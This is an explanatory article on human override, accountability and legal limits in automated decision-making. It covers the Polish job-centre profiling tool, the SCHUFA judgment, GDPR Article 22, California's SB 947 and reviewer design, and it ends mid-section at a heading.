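# Human override and accountability in automated decision-making, and the question of AI rights

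## Automated decisions, human overrides and AI rights: the basic ideas

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a loan or whose job application goes forward. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence, and some only adds up points under rules that an official wrote. A human override occurs when a person rejects, changes or reverses the software's output in a particular case. Laws and company policies rely heavily on overrides, on the assumption that a well-placed person will catch the software's mistakes. Much of the practical difficulty is in determining whether that person can do so and who is accountable when a mistake gets through. A separate debate, mostly among philosophers and lawyers, concerns whether AI systems could hold rights. The two subjects overlap on the power to switch a system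 off, because human control relies on that power and a right held by an AI system might restrict it.

### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or in practice determines. Decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to the person who formally decides. Neither definition depends on AI. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, covers both systems that run on fixed rules and systems that use machine learning.

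*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts an automatic step as a decision only if it involves evaluation. A business that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and its payment system merely applies it. But if a lettings platform's software weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease, the software has done the evaluation. Some cases are harder to classify. A long table of points is also a rule that a human set in advance, yet it clearly evaluates the people it scores.

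The boundary between an automated decision and decision support causes more trouble, because a person can have the formal right to decide but little real influence over the decision. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) examines an example from Poland, where a simple rule-based tool advised job centre caseworkers from 2014 to 2019 on how to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with different access to help such as training. According to *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, the tool used 24 pieces of data. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for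 example, had 22 permitted replies. Around 30% of people were placed in the third group, to whom the job centres offered little in practice.

Formally, clerks made the final decision and could accept or refuse the computed result on screen. According to early statistics, they refused it in just under 1 in 100 cases. That rate proves nothing by itself, because it would be appropriate for a tool that was right 99 times in 100. It looks bad because clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, even though clerks almost always let its results stand.

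Practice also varied by area. AlgorithmWatch reported that in many areas the computer made the final decision, while elsewhere clerks treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. The same software therefore automated decisions in some areas and supported human decisions in others, and examining the software alone would not have shown how it was used.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, accounts for some of this pattern wherever it occurs, though in Poland the workload and the supervisors probably contributed as much. Whatever the cause, the EDPS recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, took a similarly practical view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German company called SCHUFA had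 produced a credit score, and banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. SCHUFA pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions, but the court ruled that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role.

Software can also shape an outcome before anyone decides it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for closer review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff decide what happens to each claim they review, but being picked is itself a burden, and most people who go through a review had nothing wrong with their payments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

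### An invented benefits agency

Complete figures are rarely available for real systems, so this example is invented. A benefits agency decides 20,000 claims a month. Its software recommends refusing 2,000 of them, and 200 of those recommendations are wrong because the claimant is entitled to the money.

The 200 errors are 1% of all claims and 10% of refusals, and a manager could truthfully report either figure. A clerk who approves every recommended refusal unread will be right nine times out of ten, which makes the errors hard for the clerk to notice. If the agency's clerks reviewed all 2,000 refusals and overrode 1 in 100, about the Polish rate, they would change 20. Even if all 20 of those refusals were wrong, 180 people would still go without money they were owed.

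### Where the person stands

A person can oversee an automated system by approving each decision, by monitoring decisions and stepping in, or by setting aims in advance and reviewing totals afterwards. Writers often describe the person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use these phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing.

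Baum and Laux call a human reviewer a gate if a decision needs the reviewer's approval to take effect, and a switch if it takes effect unless the reviewer objects. Suppose a clerk who reviews an agency's refusal letters is ill one day. If the clerk is a gate, the letters wait, but if the clerk is a switch, they all go out, including the wrong ones. The two arrangements might look identical on the clerk's screen. They are also adjacent on a well-known scale of automation levels, as level 5 (the computer acts if the human approves) and level 6 (the human has a limited time to veto), but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them.

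The delay before a review matters less than whether the reviewer can change a decision before it does any harm. This is possible if an agency holds a week's refusals until a reviewer has looked through them, but not if it shows the reviewer a log of letters already in the post.

Some overseers set aims and review totals rather than checking individual claims. At the agency, a manager might rule in advance that the software may never recommend refusal merely because a document is missing, then read the monthly figures and adjust the rules. Adjusting the rules can spare next month's claimants a wrong refusal, but it does nothing for the 200 people the agency has just turned down. However, the manager may see at once from the totals that wrong refusals cluster among, say, people with irregular hours, which a clerk who sees one file at a time will not notice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026),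 in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, recommend layers of oversight for this reason: one person corrects single outputs as they appear, another watches the system's behaviour over many cases and has it retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the legal and contractual duties.

A person can hold one of these positions without overseeing anything, as when a gatekeeper just clicks "approve" all day. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gatekeeper. This is plausible, but their argument is conceptual and they do not measure the effect. They also concede that staying alert is harder for someone who watches a process than for someone who takes part in it. Often the same person has to do both, and someone who helps run a process is badly placed to judge it, so Baum and Laux suggest a second, independent overseer at another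 level of the organisation.

### Overriding, stopping, appealing and forbidding

The phrase "human intervention" is too broad to be useful. Gaube and colleagues apply it to everything from correcting one output to redesigning the system. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) uses it to mean acting on an algorithm's output with the competence and authority to change it. UK guidance reserves it for a review after the decision. The phrase refers to at least four different powers, and an organisation can have any one of them without the others.

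An override changes a single output. If a clerk at the invented agency opens a file, sees that the income figure belongs to a different person with the same name, and grants the claim, the other 199 wrong refusals still stand.

A stop halts the whole system. If the agency traces the software's errors to a faulty data feed, stopping the software prevents more wrong refusals. Stopping it also delays the 18,000 claims a month that the software does not recommend refusing, unless somebody can process them another way. An agency might sensibly let every clerk override a decision but only a few managers stop the system.

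In an appeal, the affected person asks someone to look again at a decision already made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this from an override by timing. Human *involvement* happens while the organisation is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the decision no longer counts as solely automated. Human *intervention* is a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision, and the decision still counts as solely automated afterwards. Appeals help only people who complain, while overrides help those whose files a clerk happens to examine closely.

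A legislature, a regulator or the organisation itself can forbid automation before a system produces any output, by ruling that software may not take a certain kind of decision or may take it only under certain conditions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets it as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations whether or not anybody complains.

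In the Polish system, job centre clerks could override any result, but the law that introduced the profiling gave unemployed people no right to challenge the computer's result or to demand that a human look at it. In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have laid down what data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish the tool.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

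When a wrong refusal gets through, the question "who was responsible?" can mean three things. Responsibility is the task of preventing the error, accountability is the duty to explain it and face the consequences, and liability is the obligation to pay for it. At the invented agency, a clerk might be responsible, the director accountable, and the agency or its software supplier liable. EU law calls the organisation that develops and supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

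Gaube and colleagues say the worst result of badly designed oversight is that a person has the task of overseeing a system without the power to do it, because this creates an illusion of control. The EDPS gives a British example of weak authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

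Under Article 5 of the GDPR, accountability means that the organisation in charge of the data must comply with the law's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article hostile to automated decision-making, describes what can happen to a claimant when accountability is missing. In 2022 a Texas father, Robert Austin, was living in a car with his young daughter when the state's automated eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had built, wrongly denied them food stamps, cash assistance and medical cover. Each time Austin called to ask why, he could not reach a person who could explain.

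The same article discusses liability using a case from Michigan, where the state's software accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million. A payment like that settles who bears the cost, but not whose job it was to check the flags.

AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little direction at each step, make it easier for everyone involved to blame someone or something else. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the UK regulator responded in October 2026 by suggesting that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. A month later the regulator added that a company's legal role depends on what it does with the data, not on the label in its contract, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection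 Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*. Both positions place the duties on people and organisations, not on the software.

### Two meanings of "AI rights"

"AI rights" can mean either rights that people have against automated decisions or rights that AI systems themselves would hold. Article 22 of the GDPR provides rights of the first kind. When it lets an organisation automate a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person may obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, also concerns the first kind, as it listed protections for the public. Someone can consistently want strong rights for people without wanting any for AI systems, or want both.

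Arguments about rights for AI systems depend on two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. Hurting a dog, on most views, wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a laptop wrongs its owner. People disagree about whether an AI system could ever have moral status.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name, and there are two kinds. A natural person has basic rights that the law recognises and does not create; at present, natural persons are human beings. A juristic person is a creation of the law for practical purposes, such as a company. The credit-scoring case had both. OQ, who had failed to get a loan, was a natural person, and SCHUFA was a juristic one. The scoring software was neither, only something that SCHUFA ran. (EU statutes write "natural or legal person" and so use "legal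 person" for the juristic kind alone. In the wider sense, both are legal persons.)

An entity can have moral status or legal personhood without having both. A company can own property and go to court, though hardly anyone thinks it can suffer, while a dog has a good claim to moral status but is property in most legal systems. A case for making an AI system a legal person might therefore rest on the system's own interests, or only on convenience, for instance to give injured people a fund to claim against. The choice affects the power to switch the system off, because a legislature that creates a juristic person decides which rights to give it and can leave out any right to keep running. The legislature does not have that freedom over the basic rights of a natural person.

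## Deciding which decisions a machine may not take alone

Before an agency designs an override, it has to settle which decisions its software may take at all. Legislators have tried four kinds of limit: banning a use of AI outright, forbidding software to decide alone, letting it decide alone if the affected person gets certain safeguards, and reserving a role for humans. The agency needs to know which kind applies, because a clerk's approval satisfies only some of these rules.

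### Four kinds of limit

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including social scoring. Nobody may use AI to rate people over time on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A benefits agency that delayed claims because of what claimants had posted about their holidays would risk breaking this ban, even if a clerk approved each delay. The EU can add to the list of banned uses. Members of the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes the target as systems that generate nude images of real people or remove the clothing from existing pictures.

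Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that software takes alone. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. The second exception matters most to governments, which can pass such a law. Many countries have copied the approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, as the EU does, while Brazil allows them but gives the affected person protections.

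The UK had the EU's rule but relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains the change. An organisation that lets software decide alone may now rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests or, for a public body, a task in the public interest. The older conditions now apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. In every case, the person affected must still receive an explanation and can still ask for a human review. A British agency could therefore automate refusals of housing support based on rent and income, but it would need consent or a substantial public interest to automate refusals of a disability benefit based on medical records.

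Shoosmiths point out that the old rule gave organisations a reason to involve a person before the decision, simply to avoid Article 22. The new Act removes that reason for most decisions, so some pointless signing-off may disappear. But a wrong refusal will then take effect before anyone reviews it, and a person will review it only if the claimant complains.

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) bars a "nonhuman entity", which includes an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician assistant or a certificate to practise medicine. It also bars such an entity from using titles such as "nurse", "doctor" or "surgeon". The law does not restrict which tools a licensed person uses, so a doctor who followed a diagnostic program's suggestion every time would not break it. Patients would at least have a doctor whose licence could be revoked.

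### When a decision is "solely" automated

Under European regulators' guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, a literal reading of "solely" would let one click by a clerk take a decision outside Article 22. The UK has now put its own test of meaningful involvement into statute, and ministers can declare whether particular activities meet it.

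A recent Austrian judgment, which Shoosmiths summarise, gives some idea of what a court will accept. The court found that several controls counted against calling a process solely automated:

- training advisers to make an independent assessment
- routine human scrutiny of the results
- keeping records
- discussing the outcome with the person concerned
- a right to independent review
- moderation of the decisions taken

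This is a sensible list, and an organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 could use it as a checklist. But every item describes a procedure, so an office could have the training, the records and the moderation and still let most of the wrong results through.

Regulators' guidance also warns that if reviewers agree with the software too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. This is a poor test on its own, because reviewers will also rarely override an accurate tool. Green thinks it may even do harm, because it rewards disagreement. In most of the research that Green reviews, people who depart from an algorithm's advice make the result worse on average.

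Green has a more basic objection to the word "solely". Most of the government systems that cause public anger, such as risk scores in courts and child welfare, already leave the final decision to a person. A rule about solely automated decisions does not cover them unless a court is willing to look beyond the formal arrangement to how decisions are made in practice.

### How the SCHUFA judgment treated a credit score

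In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU examined the credit score behind a bank's refusal to lend to an applicant known as OQ. After the refusal, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting as a business secret.

The court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include a computed probability that someone will repay, and computing that probability was plainly automated. The article also requires a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The court found such an effect, relying on the German court's finding that banks almost always followed a low score. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score itself falls under Article 22.

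The court's main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe one because it had taken no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had computed the score.

The judgment sets no threshold for how heavily a lender must rely on a credit score before Article 22 applies. The article clearly applies if a bank refuses nearly every applicant with a low score, and probably does not if the bank refuses half of them after reading their bank statements, but many cases fall between these two. The court also did not ban credit scoring. One of the exceptions to Article 22 might still apply, and the court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

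The legal position of a company that sells scores therefore depends on what its customers do. If the invented benefits agency bought risk scores from a supplier, and its clerks refused nearly everyone who scored badly, the supplier might be taking decisions under Article 22 without dealing with a claimant.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU is considering whether to rewrite the article, as the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's data laws. The proposal would have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regards this clarification as the most useful part. Lenders could then defend instant automated refusals more easily, since at present an applicant can reply that a clerk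 could have made the decision.

Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been less keen on the change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, reported that a draft of the Council's first compromise text had dropped it entirely. Barczentewicz, who wanted the change, describes a later draft from May 2026 in which the Council kept much of the rewrite but restored the old wording, a "right not to be subject" to such decisions. That wording preserves the prohibition in principle that the CJEU endorsed. The Council also moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence judges but does not bind them.

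The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. That may take a while, given the more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package that the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026). Until the two institutions adopt an agreed text, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

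### California's rule on firing and discipline

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", also forbids relying solely on automation, but it specifies what the human has to do in much more detail than Article 22. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The National Law Review describes California as the first US state to require meaningful human oversight of certain employment decisions made with AI.

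The law covers firing and discipline of employees, but not hiring or contractors. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the bill at first protected "workers" and also covered "deactivation", which means a platform cutting off a driver or courier's account. Legislators removed both terms before passing the bill.

Crowell & Moring's *California's “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the law. Suppose a warehouse's software scores its packers and recommends dismissing one of them for low output. The employer may not dismiss the packer on that recommendation alone. If the employer relies *primarily* on the recommendation, a person must corroborate it, using the underlying data or other relevant information. The law does not define "primarily", and the firm expects early lawsuits to centre on the word. Once it is clear that the software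 played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it complied with the law.

Corroborating material can include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews, witness interviews and relevant online customer reviews. At the warehouse, a manager might compare the score with the raw scanning records and talk to people on the same shift. If the manager finds that the packer's scanner was broken for three days, the score is misleading, and the employer may not use it to support the dismissal. The employer also may not use the score if the manager finds nothing wrong with it but cannot corroborate it. The restriction applies to the score, so the employer could presumably still dismiss the packer on separate evidence, such as proof of theft.

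If the software's output is corroborated and the employer goes ahead with the dismissal, the employer must tell the packer in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the output. The law exempts some defence and aerospace work, and a union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

Corroboration is a better test than "meaningful involvement" because a court can ask to see the evidence. But the evidence may not be independent. A supervisor who sees the software's scores every week may write an evaluation that repeats them, which would then appear to confirm the score. A careful employer would give more weight to records that predate the score or come from people who never saw it. It would also tell reviewers to look for evidence against the recommendation, since anyone who searches a long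 personnel file for something negative will probably find it.

### Choosing a limit

Where the law leaves an organisation some freedom, four features of a decision help determine the right limit. The first two are how badly an error would hurt the person and whether anyone could undo the harm. A family might lose its home after a month without benefits, and paying the arrears later would not restore the tenancy.

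Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, uses these two features to place systems on a four-level scale. An agency's answers to a questionnaire about its system determine the level.

| Level | Likely effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | Moderate impact, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide alone |
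| III | High impact, lasting and hard to reverse | A human must decide |
| IV | Very high impact, permanent and irreversible | A human must decide |

At the upper two levels, the agency must also build specific points for human intervention into the process. The scale lets an agency avoid the extremes of assigning a person to every case or to none, and it forces someone to think about the harm before the system goes live. But it requires a human at the upper levels regardless of whether one would help, which depends on two further features.

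One consideration is how much discretion a decision needs, meaning judgement that no rule written in advance could replace. Checking whether someone's income is below a limit needs none, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment needs a lot, because nobody can list all the good reasons beforehand. Green argues that the more discretion a decision needs, the less suitable an algorithm is, even for giving advice, because people give extra weight to the factors it highlights.

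The other consideration is whether a reviewer could detect an error. If the software has matched a claimant to another person's income record, a clerk who compares the record with a payslip can see the mistake. But if the software predicts that a claimant will still be unemployed in a year, the clerk has nothing to compare the prediction with. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Good design can help a reviewer, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires some design measures, but no design can show the clerk whether the claimant will be unemployed in a year.

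A ban on letting software decide alone makes sense when an error would be serious and a reviewer could spot it. If nobody could spot a serious error, a reviewer would mostly just sign off on the software's output, so the organisation should either not use the software for that decision or rely on evidence of its accuracy instead of on the reviewer. Decisions that need a lot of discretion belong with people from the start. Where errors would be small and reversible, automation with a right to complain may be enough.

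### The agency's refusals and approvals

At the invented agency, 200 of the software's 2,000 recommended refusals a month are wrong, and a wrong refusal can do severe harm that is hard to undo. Many of the errors concern facts in the file, so a clerk with enough time could find them. Some refusals also depend on discretion, such as whether to excuse a missing document. All of these features count against letting the software refuse anyone on its own.

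The 18,000 approvals are different because a wrong one mainly costs the agency money, and the agency can correct the payment the following month. Most approvals also take little discretion, since they just apply income limits. The agency could let the software approve these claims and check a random sample afterwards.

This division also saves the clerks' time for the cases that need it. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 2,000 refusals a month takes about 667 hours, the work of roughly five full-time clerks. If the same five clerks had to approve all 20,000 claims, they would have two minutes for each and would probably stop reading them. Requiring a human for every decision can therefore protect claimants less than requiring one only for refusals.

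When the software approves less than the claimant asked for, the decision is partly a refusal, and the agency should send the claim to a clerk. Overpayments can also hurt claimants if the agency later demands the money back, so its leaders should decide in advance who bears the cost of the software's mistakes.

The law may not separate approvals from refusals in the same way. Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, since granting a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing it does. An EU agency would therefore need one of the exceptions, most likely an authorising law, before its software could approve claims alone. In Canada, the agency might need to treat approvals and refusals as separate systems, because the questionnaire grades a system as a whole rather than each outcome it can produce.

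### Whether to use an algorithm at all

Green thinks rules about human oversight start from the wrong question. They are written as if the algorithm will be used, and specify only where a person should be involved. Policymakers can then approve an algorithm they distrust on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, without anyone having to show that the person can. Green therefore considers a weak safeguard worse than none, because it makes a bad system easier to adopt.

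In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to do that.

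Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency must publish a written justification. It must first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is, such as, in Green's view, police facial recognition. It then weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can mainly or wholly make decisions that need little discretion, while people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit.

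If the plan involves human review, the agency has to show that the review works. Green suggests testing it in experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, then with the officials who will use the system, and monitoring it after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body must approve the justification. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using the technology.

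One objection is that human decisions are also slow, biased and inconsistent, yet officials do not have to publish a justification for continuing to rely on them. Green accepts much of the evidence for this, citing research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Some of Green's evidence against human oversight also supports this objection. In several American studies, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This is an argument against both relying on judges to correct an algorithm and leaving the decision to them alone.

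Delaying the approval of software can also harm people. Suppose an agency's clerks wrongly refuse benefits to 300 people a month, and software would reduce that to 200. A six-month approval process would then lead to 600 more people being wrongly refused. If the software made more errors than the clerks, the same delay would protect people. Nobody can tell which is true without measuring the errors of both, and agencies rarely know the error rate of their existing staff.

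Green's proposal accounts for some of this criticism. Green judges an algorithm's trustworthiness in relative terms, favours automation where little discretion is needed, and warns that too much human involvement in such decisions could make them worse. Green also points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm need not keep its old process. But in the mixed cases the default still favours people without requiring them to prove anything.

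Some of that asymmetry can reasonably be defended. One clerk's bad habits affect only that clerk's files, and another clerk may decide differently, but a fault in software affects every similar claim at once, as the false fraud accusations in Michigan showed. That justifies testing software more thoroughly before an agency uses it. The clerks' error rate still belongs in the comparison, and an agency that follows Green's procedure should publish it alongside the software's.

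## Designing an override that a reviewer can use

Suppose the invented agency adopts the division described above: its software may approve claims alone, but a clerk must examine each of the 2,000 refusals it recommends every month. The agency still has to design that examination, and a small omission can ruin it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a manager who gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but has never received instructions for correcting it. (The authority had published its final guidelines by the end of July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).)

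### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work back to four conditions that an effective reviewer must meet:

- *Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. An override that the office ignores by default does not count.
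- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge to notice that something is wrong and to know what would put it right.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or very bored person may lack.
- *Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the other interests involved.

A reviewer who lacks any one of these is ineffective. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its results whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person has the power, knowledge and self-control, but makes the outcome worse.

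Real authority matters for more than one condition. If a supervisor cancels every override, the clerk has no causal power. If the clerk has the power but is afraid to use it, the clerk lacks what the EDPS calls agency, its term for the self-control condition.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An agency that gives a clerk two minutes and half the file therefore cannot fairly blame the clerk for a wrong refusal. People in the clerk's position seem to sense this. In an experiment involving a drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome.

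The four conditions overlap with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things, labelled (a) to (e), as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table broadly follows Sterz and colleagues' comparison.

| Condition | Related abilities in Article 14(4) | At the agency |
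|---|---|---|
| Causal power | (d) disregard, override or reverse an output; (e) interrupt the system | The clerk can turn a refusal into an approval, and the claimant gets paid |
| Epistemic access | (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it; (c) interpret its output | The clerk knows where the software tends to fail and why it recommended refusal |
| Self-control | (b) remain aware of automation bias; (d) and (e) again, since the clerk must be free to use them | The clerk has enough time and is alert |
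| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | The clerk has no reason to prefer refusals |

Apart from intentions, the main gap in Article 14(4) is that it mentions the system's output but not its input. A clerk might understand that the software recommended refusal because of a high income and still not notice that the income belongs to somebody else. The agency should therefore show reviewers the underlying records, even if its supplier's manual covers only the scores.

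An agency that buys its software also depends on the supplier for information that the supplier may not have. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The agency should find out whether the supplier has the information before signing the contract, because it has little leverage afterwards.

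Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those uses include judging eligibility for public benefits. If the agency's software only applies fixed rules that people wrote, it may not count as AI under the Act, but its reviewers will need the same things.

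Neither the Act nor the four conditions specify how much power or knowledge a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately, because a factory robot and a benefits claim need different kinds of oversight. The agency has to decide it through its design choices.

### Review before or after the decision takes effect

Reviewing a refusal before it takes effect can prevent harm that a later review could only repair. The EDPS mentions people whom the police arrest and search because a system picked them out, then release once a human has assessed the case. The human corrects the error, but only after the arrest and search. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a decision reviewed only after it takes effect also still counts as solely automated.

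The drawback is that claimants whom the software rightly refused wait longer to hear, and so wait longer to appeal or look for help elsewhere. A growing backlog also puts pressure on clerks to process files without reviewing them carefully. The agency checks approvals afterwards because delaying them would do more harm than most of the errors an earlier check would prevent.

Some organisations that responded to the Dutch consultation suggested that a person could also step in before the software produces anything, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. At the agency, a clerk could confirm that an income record belongs to the claimant before the software uses it. This would prevent one kind of error, and the clerk would not yet have a recommendation to defer to. The later review would still be needed, because a clerk who checks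 the inputs does not see what the software does with them, and the ICO does not treat entering data as meaningful involvement in the decision.

For refusals, the agency should make the reviewer a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and accept that some claimants will get a late answer.

### All cases, a sample or only the uncertain ones

Reviewing a sample takes little staff time. If clerks looked at a random 10% of recommended refusals, they would read 200 files a month and find about 20 wrong refusals if they caught every error in the sample. The other 180 wrong refusals would go out unexamined. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but points out that it does not protect people outside the sample, and that a small sample can miss errors concentrated in one group. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The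 ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not meaningful involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

A more selective approach is to review only the refusals with low confidence scores. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 refusals have low scores, and that these contain 120 of the 200 errors. If clerks missed nothing, they would find 60% of the errors by reviewing 30% of the files. But the other 80 errors would be in files with higher scores, which nobody would review. These would probably include cases of mistaken identity. If the software has matched a claimant to a well-paid stranger, the income is far above the limit, so the refusal gets a high confidence score.

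Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version of this idea, called conformal prediction. The software gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions. This divides up work well, but it is a poor override because the reviewer cannot choose the right answer when the set leaves it out.

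Reviewing every case avoids these gaps in principle, but reviewers may still read only some cases closely. *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on employers who use automated scores in recruitment, includes a case study of a hiring manager trained to review every candidate after software has marked them red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications, where candidates are least likely to suffer from a mistake, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

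The agency's 2,000 refusals are few enough to review in full, so it should sample only the approvals. Confidence scores can still help it decide which refusals get extra time.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

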